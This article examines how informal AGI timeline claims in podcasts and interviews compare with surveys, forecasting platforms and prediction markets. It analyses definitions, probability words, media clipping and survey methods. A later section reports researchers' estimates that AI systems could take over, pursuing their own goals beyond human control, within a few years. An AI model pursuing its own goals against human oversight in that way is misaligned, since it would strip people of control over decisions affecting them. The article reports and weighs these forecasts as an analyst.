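# How informal timeline claims in podcasts and interviews shape collective AI forecasts

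## What is an informal timeline claim?

An informal timeline claim is a spoken or offhand statement about when an artificial intelligence (AI) milestone will arrive, made without a fixed question, definition or scoring rule. Many people who build or study AI say on podcasts or in interviews when they expect it to match human ability. In late November 2026, for example, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked two guests how soon they expected "extreme superintelligence", AI far beyond human ability. One guest, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, gave a date for a slightly different milestone, when AI systems do all the work of AI research themselves. He called this "slightly more likely than not in 2027" and said it might come in 2028 or 2029.

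In his written introduction to the episode, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) put it more briefly, writing that Kokotajlo "expects superintelligence next year". Kokotajlo may well hold both views, since he also thinks progress will probably speed up a lot once AI automates its own research. Still, automated research and superintelligence are separate milestones, and the introduction omits his odds. It also changes the forecast of the other guest, Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. On air, Erdil gave a 10 to 20% chance of a runaway improvement in AI software over the next three years. The introduction puts the chance at around 20% before 2029, a deadline nearly a year earlier.

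None of this is careless by the standards of conversation, but it shows what an informal claim lacks. Kokotajlo gave rough odds and a year, which is more than most speakers do, yet nobody wrote down what "fully automated" would mean. It is unclear, for example, whether a company would qualify if AI systems ran every experiment while people still chose which ones to pay for. And if 2027 passes without the event, Kokotajlo loses only some standing with people who remember the claim.

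Many claims are less precise. On a podcast released on 6 December 2026, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said humanity was "on the eve of the singularity", a hypothetical point at which AI advances too fast for people to control or understand. Sanders (2026) notes in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* that the singularity has no agreed threshold or set date. "Eve" suggests soon, but it is hard to say what observation, in which year, would prove Altman wrong.

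### The formal alternatives

Researchers have three main ways of collecting forecasts more rigorously. One is structured elicitation, which means asking selected people the same defined question and recording their answers as probabilities or dates. This is usually done by surveying AI researchers. A respondent might give the year by which they think a milestone has a 50% chance of being reached. Because everyone answers the same wording, the researchers can combine the answers and ask the question again later.

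A forecasting platform is a website, such as Metaculus, where people enter probabilities and change them whenever they like. No money is at stake, but the site scores each forecaster once the outcome is known. Scoring requires resolution criteria, which are written rules for deciding whether the predicted event happened.

Prediction markets also need such rules, but their participants trade with money. They buy and sell a contract that pays, say, $1 if an event happens by a given day and nothing otherwise. If the contract costs 30 cents, someone who believes the event has a 50% chance expects to gain 20 cents by buying it, which pushes the price up, while someone who puts the chance at 10% has a reason to sell. The price therefore works roughly as a probability. It is imprecise partly because a trader's money stays locked up until the question resolves, which could take many years for a question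 about the 2040s.

Before a podcast remark can go on a platform or a market, someone has to operationalise it by turning it into a claim that observers could agree was true or false by a given day. Kokotajlo's remark might become "by 31 December 2027, at least one AI company will announce that no human takes part in its research". But if a company automated its research without announcing it, or kept a few people on for legal reasons, the claim could be false even though what Kokotajlo had in mind had happened.

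"Informal" describes the statement, not the speaker, so a careful forecaster can make both formal and informal forecasts. For example, Kokotajlo's organisation, the AI Futures Project, publishes long written scenarios, and he also talks on podcasts.

### What AGI means

Most public claims are about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most or all cognitive work. According to the online archive *Timeline of AI timelines*, the physicist Mark Gubrud was probably the first to use the phrase, in a 1997 discussion of automated military production. It stayed within technical papers for years, and its meaning has since shifted, as Musser observes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*.

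"Most or all" can be read in many ways. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND that was drafted by language models and checked by human researchers, lists eight definitions. OpenAI's charter refers to systems that can do "most economically valuable work". Survey researchers have often asked about high-level machine intelligence, which in one version means AI that can carry out most professions at least as well as a typical person. Some forecasters require AI to match the best human professionals in virtually every cognitive task. Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors instead score AI on ten areas of human cognition, such as reasoning and memory, and on their scale GPT-4 reached 27% and GPT-5 57%. "Transformative AI" is defined by its effect, as AI that changes the world at least as much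 as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, uses "powerful AI" for systems at or above Nobel-prize level in most fields that can work on their own for days or weeks.

Definitions of AGI differ largely because people use the term for different purposes. An economist wants a definition based on measurable effects on output and wages. A safety researcher may care most about when AI can improve itself, regardless of how well it does office work. For some years, reaching AGI was a trigger in a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft. That is no longer the case, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, now calls AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (quoted in Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*).

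Two well-informed people can disagree about whether AGI has already arrived. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, Brockman told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). He left it to users to decide whether Astra qualified. Seven weeks later, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said AGI was another two to three years away. By AGI, Hassabis means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, according to Kanchwala, in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. The two men's dates may therefore not refer to the same event.

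Speakers also date different stages of the same development. Sarma and colleagues separate the first existence of a capability, probably inside the company that built it, from its spread into ordinary products and from its measurable effect on society. The gaps between these stages can be long. American factories took two to four decades to turn electrification into sector-wide productivity gains. Software spreads faster, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months, so the gaps may be shorter for AI. But a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

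### One forecast, several dates

Once a speaker has settled on a definition, only the date remains uncertain. A full answer is a probability distribution, which gives a probability for each possible year. The table shows an invented example for a forecaster speaking at the end of 2026.

| Year | Chance that AGI arrives in that year | Chance that it has arrived by the end of that year |
|---|---|---|
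| 2027 | 10% | 10% |
| 2028 | 15% | 25% |
| 2029 | 10% | 35% |
| 2030 | 6% | 41% |
| 2031 | 4% | 45% |
| 2032 | 3% | 48% |
| 2033 | 3% | 51% |
| 2034 to 2045 | 2% a year, 24% in all | 75% |
| After 2045, or never | 25% | – |

The modal year, the single most likely one, is 2028. The median, the date by which the forecaster thinks AGI is 50% likely to have arrived, falls in 2033. The median is later because the distribution is lopsided. AGI cannot arrive before the present, so the early possibilities fall within a few years, while the late ones spread over decades.

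This forecaster could honestly say "2028 is the most likely year", "probably not within three years", or "even odds by 2033". A listener who hears only "2028" will think the forecaster expects AGI that year, although the table gives 2027 and 2028 a combined chance of 25%. Erdil's numbers have a similar spread. He gives an intelligence explosion (AI rapidly improving AI) before 2029 about one chance in five, and his median for full automation is 2040.

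Titles have the same problem as sound bites. The best-known scenario by Kokotajlo and his colleagues is called *AI 2027*, but Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* has the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated".

### Who makes these claims, and where

Such predictions are much older than podcasts. Herbert Simon, a founder of AI, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Today's speakers fall into a few groups, though people move between them.

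Heads of AI companies, such as Altman, Hassabis and Anthropic's Dario Amodei, get the most attention. They see systems before the public does, but they also have investors to persuade and staff to recruit. Researchers like Erdil are closer to the technical work and usually have less of a public role to maintain. Independent forecasters work outside the companies, though some used to work inside them, like Kokotajlo, who was at OpenAI until 2024. The hosts of a podcast by 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, said that he refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement when he resigned, which put equity worth millions of dollars at risk.

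Podcast hosts belong on the list too, because they choose the questions and write the summaries, and some argue positions of their own. Patel opened the November episode by telling his guests that he had explained why extreme superintelligence could come soon.

Long interviews suit this kind of talk. A question about dates takes no technical knowledge to ask or follow, and it sets up whatever else a guest might say about jobs or danger. Patel built his episode around that question. The first chapter is about whether superintelligence will come by 2029, and a later one collects predictions for 2027. Guests have well over an hour, so they can give reasons and qualifications that a news report would cut. The published transcript makes every sentence easy to quote.

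The mood of the interview also matters. John Collison, who co-founded the payments company Stripe, opens Cheeky Pint's October 2026 interview with Altman, *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence* (2026), by saying "We're going off script. Just having a beer." Ben Horowitz, a venture capitalist, was one of Altman's hosts in December. Interviewers like these are often the guest's peers, and they have less reason than a reporter to press for a definition or bring up the date the guest gave last year.

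### From remark to decision

An offhand date could matter a good deal if it spreads. News outlets might clip and report the remark, and forecasters might then factor it into their own estimates. An investor or official might cite the date, or the forecasts it has moved, when deciding what to do. The whole chain is plausible, but evidence that one step happens does little to show that the next one does.

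Clipping is the easiest link to document, because anyone can compare a headline with the original words. Hassabis told the *Wall Street Journal* in October 2026 that AGI was two to three years off, which means late 2028 to late 2029. The French site 24matins headlined its story *Demis Hassabis prévoit l'arrivée de l'AGI dès 2028* (2026), or "as early as 2028". The article mentions 2029, but the headline gives only the early end of the range. The Next Web also clipped Brockman's remarks from his September briefing. According to Fried, Brockman said that people could eventually come to see Astra as the arrival of AGI. The Next Web ran Constantin's (2026) report under a much firmer headline, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*.

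Forecasters certainly know of such remarks, but it is harder to establish whether they adopt them. In a podcast from the research organisation Epoch AI, two researchers used "Dario" as a unit of distance when comparing their timelines, and one said the gap between them was perhaps as wide as the gap between himself and Amodei. This proves that they were familiar with Amodei's views, but not that they deferred to him, which would mean adopting his forecast out of trust without working through the reasons. Nor does it prove anchoring, in which a number someone has just heard pulls their own estimate towards it. Audience size is similarly limited as evidence, since video versions of *AI 2027* have had millions of views, but the view count doesn't show whether any viewers changed their forecasts.

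Showing that a remark changed forecasts would require forecasts from before and after it, plus some way to rule out other causes. Model releases are a serious alternative explanation. Prediction markets often shift towards earlier dates after a major release, as Sarma and colleagues point out, and company heads talk most about AGI at those moments. Brockman welcomed reporters to "the AGI era" on the day Astra came out. If forecasts had moved that week, the release would have explained the change at least as well as his remark.

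It is harder to show that a claim influenced investors and officials. In July 2026 Altman said on the podcast *Invest Like The Best* that AGI was very close. *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*, a piece by 龙 on a Chinese financial news site, repeated the remark, so it reached people who trade shares. Finding out whether any of them traded on it would take records of their reasons. Officials leave more written evidence, and the European Commission has cited statements by company heads in support of a forecast in its president's speech. Even a citation can mislead, though, since an official who has already settled on a policy may look for a famous name to support it. Showing that the remark made a difference requires grounds for thinking that the decision would have been different without it.

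## What does a speaker mean by "AGI in two or three years"?

When Demis Hassabis said in October 2026 that AGI was two to three years away, he did not explain what the range meant. It could be a rounded median, the period in which he thinks AGI is most likely to arrive, or the earliest dates he finds realistic, and for one person those could be years apart. A listener would also need to know how confident he is, what he would count as AGI, and whether the date depends on conditions such as a steady supply of chips. He may not have been making a forecast, since the head of a company can name a date as a target for staff or a pitch to investors.

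Speakers often make one part of a forecast precise and leave the rest vague. According to Fortune (2025), Altman told the German newspaper *Die Welt* that he would be "very surprised" if the world had no "extraordinarily capable models" by 2030, meaning models that do things people cannot. The deadline is clear, and "very surprised" suggests a probability of perhaps 90% or more. But the milestone is vague, because chess programs have for decades done things people cannot. Fortune (2025) also reported Altman's suggestion that superintelligence might be possible in "a few thousand days". That milestone is more ambitious, but the date is very loose, since the phrase could mean two thousand days (five and a half years) or five thousand (nearly fourteen years).

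### What people hear in "likely" and "could"

In 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the people responsible for the estimate, recounted in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that he had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, but an official who read the estimate had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. When Kent asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

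Later researchers found a similar spread among ordinary readers. For a 2018 article in *Harvard Business Review*, Andrew Mauboussin and Michael Mauboussin asked about 1,700 people to assign probabilities to such phrases. Most answers for "real possibility" fell between 20% and 80%, so a listener learns very little from the phrase.

Defining a probability word in advance doesn't ensure that readers will interpret it as intended. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change officially defines "likely" as a chance of at least 66% and "very likely" as at least 90%. David Budescu and colleagues (2009) gave people sentences from the panel's reports and asked what probabilities they were meant to convey. Readers' estimates were generally closer to 50% than the official definitions, even when they could consult those definitions. Their estimates were closer to the intended values when the sentence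 gave the number next to the word.

Karl Halvor Teigen and Petra Filkuková (2013) found that people tend to use the word "can" for outcomes at the extreme end of what is possible, while listeners take those outcomes to be fairly probable. If "could" works the same way, a speaker who says that AGI could arrive by 2028 may mean the earliest date they take seriously, and the audience may hear a date they should expect. None of these experiments were about AI, so this is an inference, though there is no obvious reason AI would be an exception.

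### Three years at different odds

The missing probability makes a large difference to the date. Suppose a speaker says "AGI within three years" and privately gives that a chance *p*. Suppose too that AGI has the same chance *q* of arriving in each year, provided it has not arrived already. The chance of getting through three years without AGI is then (1 − *q*)³, which must equal 1 − *p*. The median is the number of years *m* at which (1 − *q*)^*m* falls to one half, so

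*m* = 3 × ln 2 ÷ −ln(1 − *p*).

If a speaker means a 25% chance of AGI within three years, and the chance is the same each year, then the yearly chance is about 9.1%. At that rate, the total chance that AGI has arrived reaches 50% after 7.2 years.

| Chance the speaker gives "within three years" | Yearly chance of arrival | Median, in years from now | Chance within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.5% | 19.7 | 30% |
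| 25% | 9.1% | 7.2 | 62% |
| 50% | 20.6% | 3.0 | 90% |
| 80% | 41.5% | 1.3 | 99.5% |

Two people speaking at the end of 2026 could therefore use the same words when one has a median in the spring of 2028 and the other in 2034. Their most likely single year doesn't distinguish them either. With a constant yearly chance, the coming year is always the most likely one, because AGI can only arrive in a later year if it hasn't arrived before then.

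Forecasters rarely have a constant rate in mind. The invented forecaster in the earlier table gave AGI a 35% chance of arriving by the end of 2029. At a constant rate, that would put the median in late 2031, but the table puts it in 2033 because the forecaster's yearly chances shrink after 2028. For people who expect AI to speed up its own development, the yearly chances grow, at least for a while, so their medians come sooner than the constant-rate formula gives.

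### Pinning down Anthropic's forecast

In a March 2025 blog post, Anthropic wrote that "we expect" powerful AI to emerge in late 2026 or early 2027, and credited this view to an essay by Dario Amodei. In the essay, Amodei was more cautious, writing that powerful AI "could come as early as 2026" but might also take much longer. The government submission that the blog post accompanied also uses "could".

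In autumn 2025, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt compared these wordings in *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, a Redwood Research post in which he tried to make the forecast testable. To him, "we expect" sounds like a probability above 50%, and "could" like a substantial chance, perhaps above 25%. The submission also contains an unqualified statement that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration", which he reads as roughly 80% by January 2029. At a constant rate, that would imply about a 60% chance by mid-2027, but if most of the probability falls late in the period, 25% would also fit. Greenblatt settles on about 50% as a working assumption.

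The milestone is harder to interpret. Amodei describes a system with Nobel-level ability that works independently on long tasks and runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. It is unclear whether a week-long task is one that would take a person a week or one that would take the AI a week. If the AI works at ten times human speed, a task that takes it a week would take a person ten weeks.

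Greenblatt avoids this problem by asking what such a system could automate. He concludes that it could do AI research with virtually no human help, at least as fast as people do it now. It could also do nearly all the remote scientific work of any given company or laboratory in most fields, and the vast majority of white-collar jobs that can be done remotely. It would not have to do all of this everywhere at once, since there might not be enough chips.

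Greenblatt would normally take "early 2027" to mean the first four months, but he allows the whole first half of the year. If AI systems obviously cannot do any of these things at the start of July 2027, he counts the forecast as false. Automated AI research is the most useful test of the three, because employees of AI companies would notice it quickly and the companies have a strong incentive to automate their own work first. It could take longer to judge whether AI can do other jobs, and a company might keep its best system private for a while.

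This is very different from the original sentence, and Anthropic could object to parts of it, so Greenblatt invites corrections. He also warns against treating the forecast as the view of everyone at the company. Amodei and co-founder Jack Clark were the only people there he knew to have timelines this short.

Greenblatt put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at around 6%. To show why, he worked backwards from a system finished in March 2027. He compressed the sequence of events in *AI 2027*, where a comparable system appears in September 2027, into about 60% of the time. On that schedule, AI would make a company's research engineers about 1.8 times as fast by March 2026, almost three times as fast by June and five times as fast by September. By December 2026, it would do virtually all of their work.

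Existing trends pointed to much slower progress. METR, which measures what AI systems can do, tracks the length of software tasks that they complete half the time, measured by how long the tasks take a skilled person. Greenblatt extended METR's trend to the end of 2026 and got about 16 hours, or 3 hours if the AI has to succeed 80% of the time. He guessed that the figures would be about half as long for the messier work inside AI companies. Replacing every research engineer by December would require a sharp break from that trend.

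Such a break could happen if AI sped up AI research. Greenblatt takes this possibility seriously, but he thinks the large speed-up comes later, when AI can do more of the job. He estimates that making engineers ten times as fast might speed up overall AI progress by only about 70%, since research also depends on things like computing power. A big new algorithm could also break the trend, though he thinks breakthroughs large enough to do so come about once a decade.

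Greenblatt has more sympathy for people who distrust the trend line itself. A year and a half before he wrote, AI systems could barely do software engineering on their own, and by the time he wrote, they were fairly good at it. Someone impressed by that pace might expect full automation after another year and a half, regardless of METR's graph. Greenblatt grants that this should make everyone less certain, but he still thinks powerful AI could come one to four years after engineering is automated, because the last few skills may be hard to train and engineering is only part of what the definition requires.

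He also set out in advance how he would change his forecast. If progress matched the fast schedule for the eight months up to June 2026, he would raise his 6% to about 15%, and would put the probability at 25% by mid-2028 and 50% by the start of 2031. His median would still be nearly four years after Anthropic's date.

The assumed 50% affects how much anyone can learn from whether powerful AI has arrived by July 2027. A listener might find Anthropic's 50% and Greenblatt's 6% equally believable beforehand. If powerful AI has not arrived, which had a 50% chance on Anthropic's view and a 94% chance on Greenblatt's, the listener should become about 65% confident in Greenblatt's view. If it has arrived, they should become about 89% confident in Anthropic's. Its absence would therefore be only mild evidence against the company's view of AI, and even weaker evidence if the company had meant 25%.

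### Forecast, goal or sales line

OpenAI posed another difficulty for Greenblatt, who could not tell how far its date for automated AI research was a prediction. In autumn 2025 the company announced a date of March 2028. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, presented this as one of its "internal goals" and added that the dates might be quite wrong. A manager can reasonably set a goal that the team has a 30% chance of meeting, because people may get more done under an ambitious deadline than a safe one. Listing such a goal as a forecast makes the company look more confident than it is.

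Altman's next date was much closer. In August 2026, he told TIME in an interview for Heath's (2026) *Inside OpenAI's Reboot* that by the end of the year OpenAI would have an internal system he would call AGI. This claim has a firm deadline, but outsiders may be unable to test an internal system, and Altman's own opinion decides whether it counts as AGI.

News reports turned the remark into several claims. *OpenAI to reach AGI bar by end-2026* (2026), from the AI newsletter Latent Space, presented it as an estimate that OpenAI would declare AGI achieved internally by December. A company can declare this whenever it likes, so that version is mostly about OpenAI's plans. *OpenAI за крок до загального ШІ*, from the Ukrainian outlet ZN.ua, quotes OpenAI as saying it "may" create such a system by then, which lowers the odds by an unknown amount. A Chinese headline from 新智元, *奥特曼最后一战！4个月后，交付AGI*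 (2026), says Altman will "deliver" AGI in four months, which suggests that customers would receive it.

The Chinese article also treats the date as a business necessity. It says Altman has to invoke AGI before OpenAI goes public in 2027, or he will face investors when a larger, profitable rival is already on the market. That gives him a reason to name an early date, but he could also believe it. Knowing that a speaker has such a motive should make a listener less inclined to take the date at face value, though it doesn't reveal what date the speaker would give in private.

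Eight days after the TIME article, Greg Brockman said he thought GPT-6 Astra already qualified as AGI. Constantin gives OpenAI's definition of AGI as systems that are generally smarter than humans, which is vague enough to allow that judgement. At the briefing, Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". Siegler concluded that AGI had become a marketing term and that OpenAI had nothing to lose by using it as one.

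Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, made a narrower claim that August, telling investors on an earnings call that AGI had been achieved "for many tasks", according to 新智元. Most definitions require AGI to be general, not just good at many tasks, so the qualification removes most of the claim. Huang also pointed to a perfect score by Nvidia's software on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which AI has to work out the rules of unfamiliar games. François Chollet, who created the test, replied within hours that the score came from the public demonstration games and did not count as a perfect score on the benchmark.

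### When the date depends on what people do

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation, gave three public lectures in Toronto in November 2026. He began by saying there was a "high risk" of an AI takeover within three years and, unlike most speakers, then explained his terms. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he defined a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue their own goals and make the important decisions on Earth, and people are as powerless to stop them as a private citizen would be against the US military. He put the risk at "something like a coin flip" if AI development continues as fast as possible, but hoped the true figure was lower because governments might slow development down.

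A week later Christiano gave different numbers in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel. He said the risk of takeover over the next year was more like 10% than 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers pressed ahead without precautions that slowed them down. The two sets of figures are compatible, even though a constant 10% a year adds up to only 27% over three years and a coin flip over three years works out to about 21% a year. The coin flip was for development at full speed, whereas the 10% allowed for some slowdown. He had also told the Toronto audience that much of the risk lay beyond the first year.

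In Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, Christiano first said there was a "reasonable chance" that AI would be much better than people at almost everything within a year. A few minutes later he put the chance of superintelligence in that time at about one in three, if nobody slows down, which shows what he meant by the vaguer phrase. The written introduction keeps this condition, but the episode's full title includes only the claim that "we could be 12 months away" from AI that can overthrow the government. The title omits the condition, and many people would take it to mean a chance higher than one in three.

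Press reports simplified the risk figures further. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Christiano accurately, but its headline turns a rough comparison between 10% and 1% into a point estimate. "Next year" could also mean 2027, but he was talking about the following twelve months. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026), in Forbes Australia, described a "three-year alarm bell", which sounds like a countdown. Wells subtitled his piece "AI will probably kill most of us", although the lecture he quotes is less definite. Christiano said it was reasonably likely that many people would die if AI took over, and the odds of a takeover were themselves about even at worst. He did say that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most people in the room, but the most likely of many causes can still have a probability well below 50%.

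Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil also put numbers on their views when Patel interviewed them later that month. Such numbers are degrees of belief, closer to betting odds than to measured frequencies, and people can easily attach one to a different event from the one the speaker meant. When Patel asked about extreme superintelligence, Erdil gave a 10 to 20% chance that a "software-only singularity" would happen within three years. In that scenario, AI systems with a fixed supply of chips improve AI research so quickly that perhaps ten years of progress happen in six months. Patel then repeated the figure to Kokotajlo as Erdil's chance of extreme superintelligence. Erdil may think that over so short a period either both would happen or neither would, but he hadn't said so.

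Patel introduced Kokotajlo as someone who thinks AI is likely to kill everyone within a few years. Kokotajlo rejected that description and said people would probably lose control of AI in a couple of years unless the companies slowed down substantially. This was a conditional forecast about control, and he did not estimate how many people would die.

Patel writes that the two guests agreed there was no huge difference between their probabilities, about 20% for Erdil and more than 50% for Kokotajlo. The difference looks bigger when converted to years. If the yearly chance is constant, Erdil's 10 to 20% over three years gives a median between 2036 and 2046. That is consistent with his 2040 date for full automation, although full automation is a different milestone. If Kokotajlo's "slightly more likely than not" for automated AI research in 2027 means 55%, and he gave it the same chance in each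 of the next two years, he would be about 91% confident that it will happen by the end of 2029.

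## Are surveys and prediction markets easier to interpret?

Formal forecasts remove some of this guesswork, since everyone answers the same written question and has to give a probability. Yet the results vary about as much as podcast guests' forecasts do. Recent surveys have produced 2030, 2047 and 2116 as the year by which something like AGI has a 50% chance of arriving, and the last two dates come from the same survey. Part of the spread is real disagreement about AI, and the rest depends on who answered, how the question was worded and how the researchers combined the answers.

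### One survey, two dates

The dates 2047 and 2116 come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues. In October 2023 they surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published in leading AI venues. One group forecast high-level machine intelligence, which arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Grace and colleagues asked them to consider what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it, and to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The group's combined forecast gave a 10% chance by 2027 and 50% by 2047.

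A smaller group forecast the full automation of labour, the point at which someone could build machines to do any occupation better and more cheaply than people. They gave it a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116.

Jobs are made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every job, or be close to it. But the dates people gave for tasks and for jobs were also more than sixty years apart in the 2016 and 2022 versions of the survey, and Grace and colleagues say they don't know why. One difference is that the people asked about jobs had already estimated when AI could replace truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and had named a job they thought would be among the last to go. Thinking about the hardest job to automate may well have led them to give a later date for all jobs.

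Readers sometimes explain a survey result in a way that the question's wording rules out. For example, Sarma and colleagues write that the 2116 estimate requires "economic deployment" as well as capability, although the question asked about feasibility in both cases.

In other surveys, a large change of definition has made surprisingly little difference. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a 2019 survey that asked when machines would do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. That is a much lower bar than "every task", the definition in the 2016 survey. Yet when Zhang's team analysed both surveys in the same way, the 50% date was 2060 for the easier definition and 2058 for "every task". Opinions could have shifted between the surveys and hidden the effect of the easier definition. Many respondents may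 also have read either definition as "human-level AI" and answered that.

### "When?" and "how likely by then?"

Grace and colleagues also asked about timing in two ways, splitting respondents at random. Half saw three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and estimated how many years it would take to reach each one. The other half saw three periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years, and estimated the chance that the milestone would arrive within each. Because the split was random, the two groups' answers should have matched. But for high-level machine intelligence, the answers from people who gave years put a 50% chance at 17 years, or about 2040, while the answers from people who gave probabilities put it at 34 years, or about 2057. Zhang and colleagues found a similar effect, with timelines 57% shorter when people gave years.

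The published date of 2047 combines the answers from both halves, so it depends partly on the decision to use each version equally often. Neither version is obviously the right one. Showing people the number 50 might suggest that half a century is a reasonable time to wait, and asking for a 50% date might push people to name a year even if they have no idea.

Podcast hosts mostly ask "when?", which is closer to the version of the survey question that produced earlier dates. If the effect carries over to conversation, a guest might name an earlier year than their answer would imply if they were asked for the chance of AGI by 2035. This is a guess, because the surveys didn't cover podcast conversations, but it is a reason to be careful when comparing an interview with a survey.

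### Combining the answers

Each person's answers gave only three points, so Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to them to get a forecast for every year, then averaged the curves. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) points out that both steps involve judgement calls.

A simple example shows what averaging can do. Suppose half of a group thinks AGI has a 50% chance of arriving within 10 years, the other half says 60 years, and everyone believes the yearly chance is constant. The average chance after *t* years is then

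1 − ½(2^(−*t*/10) + 2^(−*t*/60)),

which reaches 50% after about 22 years. Nobody in the group gave that date, and it is much earlier than the midpoint of 35 years. People with short timelines dominate the early part of the averaged curve, because the others add only a little probability there.

Zhang and colleagues instead took the median of the numbers that describe each person's curve. This barely changed the 50% date for their 2019 data, but it made the combined curve steeper, which affects statements like "a 10% chance by 2027". They also note that a gamma curve eventually reaches 100%, so it cannot represent a respondent who thinks AI may never reach the milestone.

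Low response rates are a common worry about surveys like these. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the team contacted around 20,000 researchers in 2023 and 15% responded. To keep people with strong views about danger from being especially likely to reply, the team offered payment and described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". Some bias remained. Researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were less likely to respond and expected high-level machine intelligence sooner, so the survey's forecast date was probably slightly too late.

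Age is a bigger problem for anyone using the 2047 figure now. The answers are three years old, whereas a podcast guest can take news into account the same day. The journal version came out two years after the survey closed. The only newer wave was in December 2024, and in October 2025 AI Impacts was still describing its results as "coming soon". Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that more than 1,000 researchers took part and that their median date for AI solving a famous open mathematical problem was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though mathematicians have yet to formally validate the result.

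The choice of people matters too. The AI Futures Project reports a median of 2030 for human-level machine intelligence among people who chose to enter a public forecasting exercise about AI in 2025. Its *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* defines the milestone as AI that beats people at every cognitive task, which leaves out physical work. That milestone is easier to reach than Grace's, and the forecasts are more recent. People who volunteer to forecast AI progress also probably had shorter timelines to begin with, and it is hard to say how much of the 17-year difference each factor explains.

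### An expert panel that answers repeatedly

The Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 and plans to run it until 2028. The institute sends the same people a new set of questions about once a month. When an answer changes, it can check whether individuals changed their minds. In a survey with new respondents each time, the answer may have changed only because different people responded.

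According to *Introducing LEAP*, the panel has more than 300 experts, including computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and people working in the AI industry. It also has 1,400 members of the public and 60 "superforecasters", named for their very accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments, mostly about world politics. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the project's white paper, reports that experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey and explained their reasoning in writing. The AI Impacts survey takes about 15 minutes, and a podcast guest may have a few seconds to come up with a date.

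LEAP asked about AGI in its eighth wave, in April and May 2026. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every primarily non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. This definition is unusually precise, but a footnote in Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) paraphrases it as beating "top human performance", which is a higher bar.

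The headline result was a median AGI date of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. But these dates are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, and the median expert gave that only an 80% chance. The experts' unconditional chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore about 0.8 × 50%, or 40%. Their conditional dates were 2039 for a 25% chance and 2065 for a 75% chance. If the probability rises steadily between 2050 and 2065, the unconditional chance reaches 50% in about 2057. Multiplying medians from separate questions gives only a rough estimate, but 2050 is probably about seven years too early as the experts' even-odds date.

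The question is also unusual in asking for the chance that more than half of LEAP's own panellists will agree that AGI exists, so that the institute can later score the answers without settling the matter itself. There is some evidence that people can forecast well when judged against other people's opinions. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned some forecasters to predict what other forecasters would say. Those forecasters were as accurate as people scored against real outcomes, and both groups were more accurate than people who faced neither kind of scoring. Still, a panellist might think AGI will exist in 2040 but not expect most of the panel to agree until 2045.

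Such answers are easy to misreport, as happened with an earlier LEAP question. The institute first announced that experts gave a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, a scenario in which AI outcompetes any human software engineer and finds new cures for cancer. It corrected this after readers objected. Panellists had estimated, on average, that 23% of the panel would later choose "rapid" as the best description of events.

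The share of votes a panellist expects an outcome to receive can differ from the probability they give it. Suppose a panellist thinks rapid progress has a 10% chance, and that 80% of the panel would recognise it if it happened. If it doesn't happen, the panellist expects 15% to choose "rapid" anyway. The expected share is then 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 15%, or 21.5%, more than twice the panellist's own probability. The AGI question in the eighth wave avoids this particular confusion because it asks for a probability.

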